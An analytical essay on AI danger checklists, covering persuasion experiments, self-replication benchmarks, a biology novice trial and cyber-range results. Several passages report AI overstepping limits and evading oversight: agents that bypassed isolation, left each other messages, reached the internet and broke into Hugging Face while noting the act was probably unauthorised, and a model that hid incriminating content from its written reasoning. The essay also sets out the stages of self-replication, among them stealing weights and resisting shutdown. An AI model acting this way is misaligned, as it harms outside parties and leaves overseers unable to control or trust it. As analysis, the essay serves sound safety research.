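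Continual learning is harder to replace than memory for facts. People improve with practice, but a model with fixed weights has to reread its notes every time. This is probably a small handicap in a campaign of a few weeks, since most of what the attacker learns is about the target and can be saved in a file. It could matter a great deal over several years, although developers train new models much more often than that.

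Burnell and colleagues' definition of memory suits a warning list better than the AGI score's definition. They observe that the split between short-term and long-term memory reflects how the brain works and may not apply to AI, so they would measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism. They also list forgetting outdated or irrelevant information as a useful ability, and compaction does something similar.

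### Planning

The AGI score gives 1 point out of 100 for planning, 1 for keeping a musical beat and 1 for judging simple patterns in music. Of these three points, GPT-5 has only the one for planning. If it lost all ability to plan but gained both musical abilities, its score would rise from 57% to 58%.

This weighting is more reasonable than it sounds in a definition meant to reward breadth, and making a good plan also requires deduction and induction, which are worth 6 points together. But the weights are close to backwards as a guide to danger, and being unable to sing in tune does not make an AI safer.

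If the threat model includes a helper, the helper can supply the plan. In OpenAI's simulated attacks, GPT-5 succeeded only a few times, and only when testers gave it a rough plan, which suggests that planning was one of the abilities it lacked. At the Critical level, the model may receive only a general goal and have to make the plan itself, so planning belongs on the checklist.

The sample question in the AGI score would be a poor test for dangerous capabilities. The task is to plan a 14-day itinerary through three European cities, with limits on flights and a friend to meet. Flights don't change in response to a traveller's plans the way defenders react to an attacker.

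### Metacognition

The AGI score has no separate entry for metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. A warning list should have one, partly because a small mistake can easily ruin a long task.

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a system gets each one right 99% of the time. If it never notices a mistake, its chance of finishing without one is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If it catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, only one step in 1,000 goes wrong for good, and the chance becomes

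0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

Outside feedback can often catch the mistakes that a system with weak metacognition misses. A program that does not work usually fails at once, so a model that writes software gets feedback whether or not it was confident in the code. Feedback from laboratory work is slower and less clear, and a beginner may not notice that something has gone wrong. Metacognition therefore matters most in tasks that give little feedback on mistakes.

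A system that knows how its reasoning looks to others may be able to hide what it is doing, which would weaken human control. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Outside tools are unlikely to replace this ability, because the overseers also control the tools.

### Theory of mind

One sample question for theory of mind in the AGI score asks whether a shopper would know that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy.

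Finding a flaw in software does not require theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe. If a checklist includes theory of mind because humans have it, purely technical attacks give no reason to keep it there. But most security also depends on people, who approve requests and decide whether to report odd messages. An attacker who can predict those decisions has an advantage.

A human criminal could do that part of the work himself, but an AI acting against its overseers has no such partner and would need to judge what they already suspect. The ability therefore belongs on lists about loss of control, and Shevlane and colleagues had already included it in their definition of deception. The crisps example would be far too easy to serve as the test.

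### Vision and hearing

AI systems take in text directly. Burnell and colleagues point out that people can't do this, since they need sight, touch or hearing to receive language. They add that a system may not need every kind of perception to behave intelligently, though each is likely to help.

Blindness and deafness would make an unadapted office job much harder for a person, but they hinder a model less at a computer, because programs, documents and records are mostly text already. The case for putting vision on the checklist is stronger than the case for hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that weak visual reasoning limits what AI agents can do in complex digital environments, and a beginner in a laboratory may want to show the model a photograph of a failed experiment. OpenAI includes images with some of the 322 questions in its virology test. But the beginner can usually describe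 the result in words, and a model can often use a text version of a program instead of its windows and buttons. Weak vision would make a model slower or less reliable at causing harm, but would not prevent it from doing so.

There is almost no case for putting hearing on the checklist. None of the four tests that OpenAI used for Astra's High rating in biology involves sound. Speech could help an attacker impersonate someone on the telephone, but a separate program can convert between speech and text. If GPT-5 lost all ability to process and produce sound, its AGI score would fall by 6 points, but OpenAI's reason for treating it as High would still apply.

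### Reaction speed

Whether a dangerous system needs speed is a harder question, because fast attacks are worse than slow ones. If an AI acts before defenders notice, they may have no chance to respond. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to recognise a hazard in time as well as correctly.

The AGI score measures how quickly a system responds to a signal, not how much work it completes in a day. A model that takes a minute to reply could still finish in an afternoon what would take a person a month, and it can write an ordinary program for anything that has to happen within a fraction of a second. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode. That mode uses the model that OpenAI treated as High in biology, and the extra time makes the model more capable.

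The rate of work affects the scale of harm, but that rate depends heavily on how many copies of a model someone can run and on what hardware, which are affordances rather than capabilities.

### A body

Hands seem essential to a biological attack, because somebody has to do the laboratory work. Much laboratory skill is also *tacit knowledge*, which people gain through practice and rarely write down. If practice were the only way to gain it, a model without a body could not have it or pass it on.

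OpenAI thinks that having to learn practical laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for novices trying to create known biological threats. It therefore asked scientists to write out procedures they had used, introduce realistic errors and describe the failed result. The model has to explain what went wrong. Astra scored above the threshold OpenAI had set from experts' scores, so it seems that a system can have at least some of this knowledge without a body.

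A system that helps a novice does not need hands, because the novice can do the physical work. The removal test gives a different answer only where no person takes part, as in OpenAI's Critical level, which covers completing the whole biological engineering process without human intervention, and Pandemic AI, which by definition has to produce a pathogen as well as design one. Even there, the system would need access to machines that can do the work, but not a body of its own. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, lists making a sandwich among the things that leading models cannot do. That is a fair point about AGI on some definitions, but it is no reason to worry less about attacks on computers.

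### Creativity

Creativity is the only human-sounding quality on this list that companies include in their own descriptions of danger. OpenAI mentions "novel strategies" in its Critical level for cyberattacks and names "creative ideation" among the important obstacles to creating a new biological threat. Its High level for biology, which concerns known threats, includes neither. A model that lacked creativity could still be very dangerous if it explained existing methods well.

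People also use the word "creativity" for several different things. Burnell and colleagues note that creative work is usually expected to be both new and good. They don't treat creativity as a separate faculty because judging what is good is so subjective, but they do cover some of its components, such as flexible thinking. The AGI score measures how readily a system produces ideas, for example by asking it to list as many uses for a pencil as possible. A model could do well on this measure without finding a new flaw in a computer system.

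Automated search can replace some human imagination. The drug-design program that proposed toxic molecules found them by generating a great many candidates and ranking them, without any flash of insight. So a warning list should include whether the system, with its tools, can produce something both new and effective.

OpenAI's tests cover only part of this. The four it now uses for the Critical level in biology measure how well a model predicts the behavior of proteins or viruses, which is relevant to design, but none tests whether it can come up with an idea. OpenAI plans to cover more paths to harm, and adding a test of this ability would be sensible, although a good one would be hard to write and perhaps unwise to publish.

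### Consciousness and emotion

An AI with feelings might fear being switched off, and fear would give it a motive to resist. This is probably the most natural reason to put consciousness or emotion on a list of dangers. Another reason is that conscious thought may be useful. Burnell and colleagues describe it as critical to human problem solving and see substantial evidence of its value in AI systems.

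Neither argument shows that a dangerous system needs conscious experience. As Bostrom argued, a system with almost any aim has a reason to stay switched on, whether or not it feels anything, just as a chess program defends its king without fear. AI systems solve more problems when they work through intermediate steps, but testers can measure that improvement without knowing whether the systems experience anything.

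Consciousness would also be an impractical entry because there is no agreed test for it, so a company could not show whether a model had crossed the threshold. A system's knowledge of itself and its use of that knowledge do matter, but situational awareness and metacognition already cover both.

### Long and unfamiliar operations

Supporters of the human yardstick can accept most of these verdicts and still object that the removal test is too easy. They can say that notes and tools may be enough for a short, familiar task, but that missing abilities matter more as tasks get longer and less familiar. Notes grow until the system overlooks the line it needs, and a tool made for one situation does not suit the next. Todd gives the example of Pokémon, a children's game that takes several days and that leading models were still bad at.

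The objection is right that short tests can hide such weaknesses, but the evidence for a fixed limit is getting weaker. In November 2026, METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours, which is more than three working days. The tasks had checkable answers and no opponent, so they cannot show how well a model would do over several weeks against people trying to stop it.

Unfamiliar work gives the objection better support. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compares both models' reasoning in the public games with a correct strategy for each game, to find out how they failed. It argues that the games combine novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, as real work does. ARC Prize has an interest in saying so, but the order of events fits its argument. When OpenAI first rated a model High in cyberattacks, in February 2026, the leading models could do almost nothing in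 these games. When it first rated one Critical, in September, that model scored 62.7% without special support. Almost everything about the models improved in those seven months, so this is only weak evidence that adaptation made the difference. The February rating shows more clearly that a model could reach the High level without being able to adapt to such games.

The objection therefore justifies keeping four abilities on the checklist: keeping track of a long task, planning, noticing one's own mistakes, and adapting to unfamiliar situations. Each becomes more important as an operation goes on or departs from what the system has seen before. In the AGI score, adaptation is worth a single point. Length and novelty don't strengthen the case for including hearing, quick reactions or emotion, because an operation that doesn't need them at the start is unlikely to need them later.

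These four also matter much more for some thresholds than for others. A system that works alone has to supply all of them, so a serious weakness in one is a reasonable part of the argument that it has not reached a level like OpenAI's Critical. When a model advises a novice, the novice can keep the notes, watch the experiment and come back the next day with another question, so the model's poor memory would not be a good reason for a company to relax its biological safeguards.

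## Persuasion and self-replication as disputed entries

Shevlane and colleagues put persuasion and self-proliferation on their 2023 list of dangerous abilities. OpenAI formally tracks neither today, while Google has a critical level for manipulation but no separate one for self-replication. The companies have much the same evidence and differ mainly in how they decide what a list is for.

### How persuasion left one list and joined another

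OpenAI tracked persuasion from December 2023, when it first published its framework, until April 2025. By then its recent models had reached the "medium" level for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. That rating would have disappeared even if OpenAI had kept tracking persuasion, because the new version of the framework removed the low and medium levels for every category. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described the change as OpenAI no longer considering mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk.

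OpenAI said that the framework covers only harms that meet its definition of severe, and that persuasion does not fit the criteria. It also argued that many of the problems need remedies "at a systemic or societal level", such as technical standards and laws for showing where pictures and videos come from. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company will deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework is meant for catastrophic risks and is only part of the company's safety work.

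Google took the opposite approach five months later, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Microsoft's February 2026 framework also includes a threshold for harmful manipulation.

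Google accepts much of OpenAI's argument. It expects manipulation to cause harm relatively slowly, and it thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. But it treats these as reasons not to spend heavily on protecting such a model from theft, whereas OpenAI's rule treats similar considerations as grounds for removing a capability from its list. Google also marks the level as exploratory and says it may change substantially.

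The dispute is mainly about severity, one of OpenAI's five criteria. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so a manipulated election would not qualify unless it led to one of those. Google's definition refers to harm "at severe scale" without limiting it to those kinds. Even if OpenAI counted a manipulated election as severe harm, persuasion might still fail its requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because the harm is slow and society can resist it.

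The argument about society-wide remedies is a weaker reason for removal. OpenAI's response to a Critical model in biology also includes society-wide remedies, such as contributing to public policy and pandemic preparedness, yet the company still tracks biology. Even when the remedies are society-wide, a government can use a threshold to judge when they are urgent.

Persuasion has since returned in OpenAI's framework for European and Californian rules, which lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as a systemic risk. OpenAI sets out three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. There is a sensible case for this, because a model may write the same paragraph for an honest campaigner and for someone running a thousand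 false accounts. Only the pattern of use distinguishes the two, and a company can monitor that only for models it runs itself.

### What the persuasion experiments found

When OpenAI dropped the category, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities were finishing the largest study of AI persuasion so far. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

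The most persuasive ordinary model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when it talked with people than when they read a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of its effect remained.

In these experiments, telling the model to pack the conversation with facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6. Giving it personal information about its target added less than half a point on average, although popular accounts of AI persuasion often feature a machine that knows its target's weaknesses.

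A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its training did. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o of similar size differed by 3.5. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent that one. This raised a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. General ability is therefore a poor guide to this danger, and even if a large developer made its own models safe, a propagandist could still obtain a persuasive one.

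These results do not show whether AI is more persuasive than a skilled person, which matters for OpenAI's requirement that a danger be new. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The AI's human competitors included world champion debaters, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

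| Human persuaders | Human effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost. The AI normally sent almost 300 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

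Much of the AI's advantage in persuasion therefore depends on how long its replies are and how quickly it produces them. A company could cap both in political conversations, though this would also make the model less useful to someone who wanted a thorough answer. But an AI that only equals a champion debater can still hold thousands of conversations at once.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI could persuade people to donate money. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence. The canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years fundraising for the charity, raised it by about 7 pence. The sum was small, but the money was the participants' own, so their donations are better evidence of changed behaviour than a rating on a scale.

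*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports another pair of experiments, with 14,779 people, in which conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. An AI's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on actions, and the fact-filled conversations that change the most minds are less effective at producing political action. A company that tested only whether a model changes opinions could underestimate what the model could get people to do.

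### Persuasion and manipulation

Google's level concerns manipulation, which its researchers define as persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro in a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, investments and health supplements. About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side, and the rest talked with the model. The model had the same kind of hidden goal in every conversation, but the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics in half of them and not to deceive anyone in the other half.

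In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when not. But telling it to manipulate did not significantly affect how often it changed people's beliefs about policy, and it did better than the cards either way. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while casting doubt on people's surroundings and vilifying other groups were associated with more. Counting tactics therefore measures a model's propensity to manipulate but not how well the manipulation works.

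The results depended heavily on subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where, without manipulative instructions, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing belief. In 22 of 24 comparisons, people in India responded differently from people in Britain or the United States. A company setting a pass mark for manipulation would have to decide whose responses to count and on which subject.

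The tactics that Akbulut and colleagues counted also differ from the methods that worked best in the British experiments. The eight tactics include false promises and false urgency but not false statements of fact. In Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive set-ups in 2025, about 30% of the AI's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, because when the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

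In the 2026 contest with debaters, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the partner had lied. A model that keeps a calm, factual tone could therefore score well on a count of manipulative tactics and still leave its audience badly misinformed.

### From a changed opinion to large-scale harm

All of these experiments measure one early step in a longer process. To do harm on the scale either company has in mind, someone would have to reach a great many people, keep their attention, and change their views for long enough to affect what they do. The change would also have to last despite the efforts of opponents, who may have the same AI.

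Getting enough of people's attention is a serious obstacle to persuasion. Conversations in the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants took part because researchers paid them. Few voters would talk to a stranger's chatbot for that long unpaid.

The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. Suppose that a campaign managed to hold one such conversation with 2% of a country's adults. The average shift across the whole population would be

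0.02 × 12.9 ≈ 0.26 points

on the day, and about 0.04 points some months later. That might matter in a very close election, if the conversations came just before it. It is a long way from control over public opinion.

The calculation would change if people heard the same arguments from an assistant they already used every day. Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, and none of these experiments measured the effects of persuasion that continues for months. The threat might come from the company that runs the chatbot, since it can decide which positions its models will argue for. Letting developers set the thresholds offers little protection in that case.

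Persuasion can cause harm without a mass audience. An AI trying to escape control might have to convince only one engineer, and a fraudster has to convince only the victims who pay. OpenAI still covers part of this risk in its research category for long-range autonomy, which includes tricking people when an attack requires it. Persuasion therefore remains on its list as a step in causing other harms.

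That is probably the best place for it on the present evidence. Experiments since 2025 have strengthened the case that AI persuasion is something new, at least in text, and the companies largely agree on the facts. They disagree about which harms are severe enough to count and, to a lesser degree, about how much a developer can do. More experiments in which strangers rate political statements will not settle either question.

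A field study might settle more. If AI conversations at realistic levels of exposure produced lasting changes in votes or large financial losses, despite active opposition, OpenAI would find it hard to keep calling the harm too small or too easy to remedy. If the effects largely vanished once researchers stopped paying people to talk, Google would have a good reason to drop its level. Even then, OpenAI would have to decide whether a stolen election is severe when nobody dies, because an experiment can't settle that question.

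### What a self-replicating model would have to do

To keep itself running outside its developer's control, a model would have to do much more than copy a file. It would need its weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, and a computer powerful enough to run them. It would have to pay for that computer or take it from someone. After installing a working copy, it would have to keep access to the machine while the owner, the developer or the police tried to shut it down.

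These requirements depend heavily on how a developer releases the model. A model has to steal its weights if the developer keeps them on its own servers, but can simply download them if they are public. Security can therefore do a lot to prevent self-replication by a closed model and almost nothing to prevent it by an open one. Google notes that its measures against people stealing weights also help to stop a model from copying its own weights out, and it covers the wider danger under its level for stealth and situational awareness.

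Money is another constraint. A copy that costs more to run than it can earn will stop when the funds run out, however skilfully it installed itself. The useful quantity is the one that epidemiologists use for a disease, the average number of new copies that each copy starts before something stops it. The following numbers are invented. If 100 copies each start 0.8 new ones on average, the next generation has 80 and the one after that 64, and the whole outbreak ends after about 500 copies. If each starts 1.2 instead, then after ten generations there are

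100 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 620

copies in the latest generation alone, and the number is still rising. A modest improvement in the model, or a modest lapse by the people hunting it, could make the difference between the two.

### Why OpenAI studies self-replication without tracking it

OpenAI calls this ability *autonomous replication and adaptation*. Under its definition, a model must survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, and must also commit crimes that together amount to severe harm, all without using any capability that OpenAI already tracks. A model that got its computers by breaking into them would therefore fall under cybersecurity.

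That last condition avoids counting the same danger twice, but it leaves a rather small category. The most obvious way for a model without money to get computing power is hacking, and OpenAI already rates Astra Critical for cyberattacks. The models most likely to replicate may be ones OpenAI would put in a different category.

OpenAI demoted the self-replication entry because it considered the threat model immature. A copy of a mediocre chatbot on a rented server does little or no harm. For the entry to meet the five criteria, OpenAI would need a believable path from such a copy to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a test that measures a model's progress along that path.

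Self-replication fits the requirement that a harm be irremediable better than persuasion does, because a company can withdraw a product but cannot recall copies running on machines it doesn't control. A self-replicating model is fairly similar to a contagious pathogen, except that it needs expensive hardware rather than just human hosts.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted the demotion of nuclear weapons but strongly disliked the demotion of self-replication. He thought the risk was plainly not immature, since models were quickly becoming more autonomous and a new set of tests, RepliBench, showed they were close to being able to replicate.

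OpenAI has not specified publicly what result would lead it to make self-replication a tracked category. Its table of responses lists what the company will do if it finds sandbagging, but the only response listed for self-replication is to convert it to a tracked category. A group of senior staff periodically reviews the research categories and can recommend that change. They would presumably want evidence on the two missing points, but the change would be harder to postpone if a rule specified the evidence in advance.

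OpenAI's framework for European and Californian rules is slightly more specific. Its examples for the highest tier of loss of control include a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity "against active countermeasures". OpenAI describes that tier as exploratory too, but the example includes active opposition, which any serious test of this ability would need.

### How close models have come

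The UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench to test the parts of self-replication separately. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

In the third quarter of 2025, the five highest-scoring models were best at simplified versions of the early stages of self-replication, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the stages in order without anyone noticing. It had found no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

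An average of 60% can make a model look closer to success than it is. Suppose that a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of two early stages and 30% of the time at each of two later ones. Its average is 60%, but if the stages are independent, its chance of completing all four in one attempt is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. Better early skills would barely help. Raising both early stages to 100% would bring the chance to only 9%, while raising both later ones to 60% would bring it to 29%. Anyone using these tests as a warning should watch the weakest stage and pay less attention to the average.

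The results partly supported OpenAI's timing, because models still could not do the hardest parts reliably a few months after it demoted the entry. But a warning list is supposed to include dangers before they arrive. A rise from under 5% to over 60% in little more than two years was a good reason to track the ability formally, even if no model could use it yet.

Models have also improved a great deal since, as METR's time horizons show, especially at long technical jobs such as installing and maintaining software on an unfamiliar machine. It would be surprising if the later stages were still as difficult for them. The break-in at another company during OpenAI's security tests is further evidence of this progress, although it falls far short of setting up a lasting copy there.

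The dispute over self-replication is mostly about facts, unlike the one over persuasion. Both sides would presumably agree that a model that spread faster than people could remove it was dangerous. They disagree about how close models are to doing this and whether it would cause severe harm by itself. Any one company can also fix only part of the problem, because good security at OpenAI would not contain a model that another developer had released for download.

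Testers could answer much of the factual question with a realistic exercise. They could put a model in a closed imitation of the internet, with paid services, identity checks and a team of defenders, and see whether it could complete every stage of replication and maintain its number of copies for several weeks. Success would justify a tracked category even before anyone understood every path to harm, because there would be little time to study those paths once nobody could remove the copies. If strong models repeatedly failed at the same stage under good elicitation, OpenAI could reasonably leave the entry where it is and monitor that stage.

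## Whether test results predict harm in the world

Exercises on that scale are slow and expensive, so companies mostly judge their models by cheaper tests and assume that a higher score means greater danger. We now have some evidence on whether that assumption holds for three entries on the warning lists. Researchers have watched beginners use AI in a real biology laboratory, AI agents have broken into a real company, and several developers have released figures on how fast their own research is progressing.

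### Biology: written tests and a laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models were outperforming experts by 2025 on tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting. Many of these tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, use questions that experts wrote in technical language. Novices have to think of the right questions themselves and notice when an answer is wrong, so the scores may not show how much a model could help them, although people often read the scores that way.

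Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could use a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for four hours each weekday. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to work with the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use any leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

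The tasks imitated the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless, common laboratory virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

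| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and people with a record of accurate predictions | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Both predictions were that AI would more than double the success rate. Five people succeeded without AI and four with it. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

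Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 100 novices in 1,000 could complete such a task with the internet, about 142 could complete it with AI, though the true figure might be anywhere from 74 to 262. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

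The AI gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, where participants most needed it to be right. People with AI therefore sent in their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the correct ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI became less convinced that it helped, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

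The trial might understate what AI can do for a determined novice. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although visual problems were common. However, those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so longer use alone would probably not have made much difference. In other respects the work was easier than it would be in a real attack, because participants had a stocked laboratory and did not have to connect the separate steps into one project.

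Companies had already begun to treat some of these models as possibly dangerous, including Claude Opus 4, which the AI group had throughout the trial, and GPT-5, which it had for the last two weeks. The result suggests that the companies' precautions may have been unnecessary for laboratory novices, but it cannot establish this because the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There is also no agreement on how much help counts as meaningful, so even a precise estimate of 1.42 would not settle whether a model had reached OpenAI's High level.

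Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, particularly as models and users improve. Their trial was the largest of its kind at the time, and the newest model it used is now more than a year old. A repeat with current models would have to be much larger, with roughly 250 people in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

### Cyberattacks: simulated networks and real break-ins

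Testers can get much closer to real conditions in computer security, because a simulated network can run the same software as a real one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds such networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

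Eight months later, OpenAI's models beat a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has stronger security and no planted way in. Each model started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the times and costs.

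| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs. The median run took much longer than the five hours in the headline. Twelve successes in a row make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. But the calculation applies only to this network under the test conditions, several of which favoured the attacker.

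No human or AI team was watching the network, so nobody responded to the intrusion, although automated protection was running on the machines. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 on. A router configuration mistake also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards too, so the result measures what they can do without those safeguards. A customer using the public version would meet more resistance.

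Other conditions made the range harder than many real targets. It had no old, forgotten systems and no real users, who in an ordinary company reuse passwords and leave them where others can find them. AISI also thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The security company Irregular tested models on real software and hardware, with more modest results. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none in the top category, elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% in each of the first three categories. Both models did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human difficulty ratings may not reliably predict which systems an AI can break.

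These results can be compared with real attacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 it described a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. In that campaign, Claude did most of the technical work, but people chose the targets and approved the important decisions. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found login details that did not work.

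Tests of the time would have led someone to expect roughly that, since GPT-5 had also needed a person's rough plan to succeed in OpenAI's simulated attacks. The comparison is loose because it sets attacks carried out by Anthropic's model against tests of OpenAI's, but in both cases the AI was a capable assistant that needed direction.

By July 2026 this had changed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the damage. Its agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to use a shared software service to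 leave one another messages and reach the internet.

The agents were looking for answers to the exercises. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but carried on. The agents found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed, discovered previously unknown flaws in the platform, and ran their own code on dozens of its servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data. According to OpenAI, Astra, which was still in development, took no part.

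GPT-5.6 Sol failed AISI's hardest range every time, so that test would not have predicted that agents running on Sol would reproduce one of the break-in methods and copy private test data from Hugging Face. Irregular's tests were a better guide, because they showed that Sol could sometimes defeat real systems. The agents at OpenAI also pooled discoveries and computing power from separate evaluations and divided the work among themselves. OpenAI believes this took them well beyond the abilities of any one agent.

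The incident also shows that real defenders can be slow. An OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the staff who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant these were. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, more than a week after the agents first used the Hugging Face login details. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's range would have finished in less than a day. The range had no defenders, which made the task easier, but a defender who took a week to notice the attack would not have changed the result.

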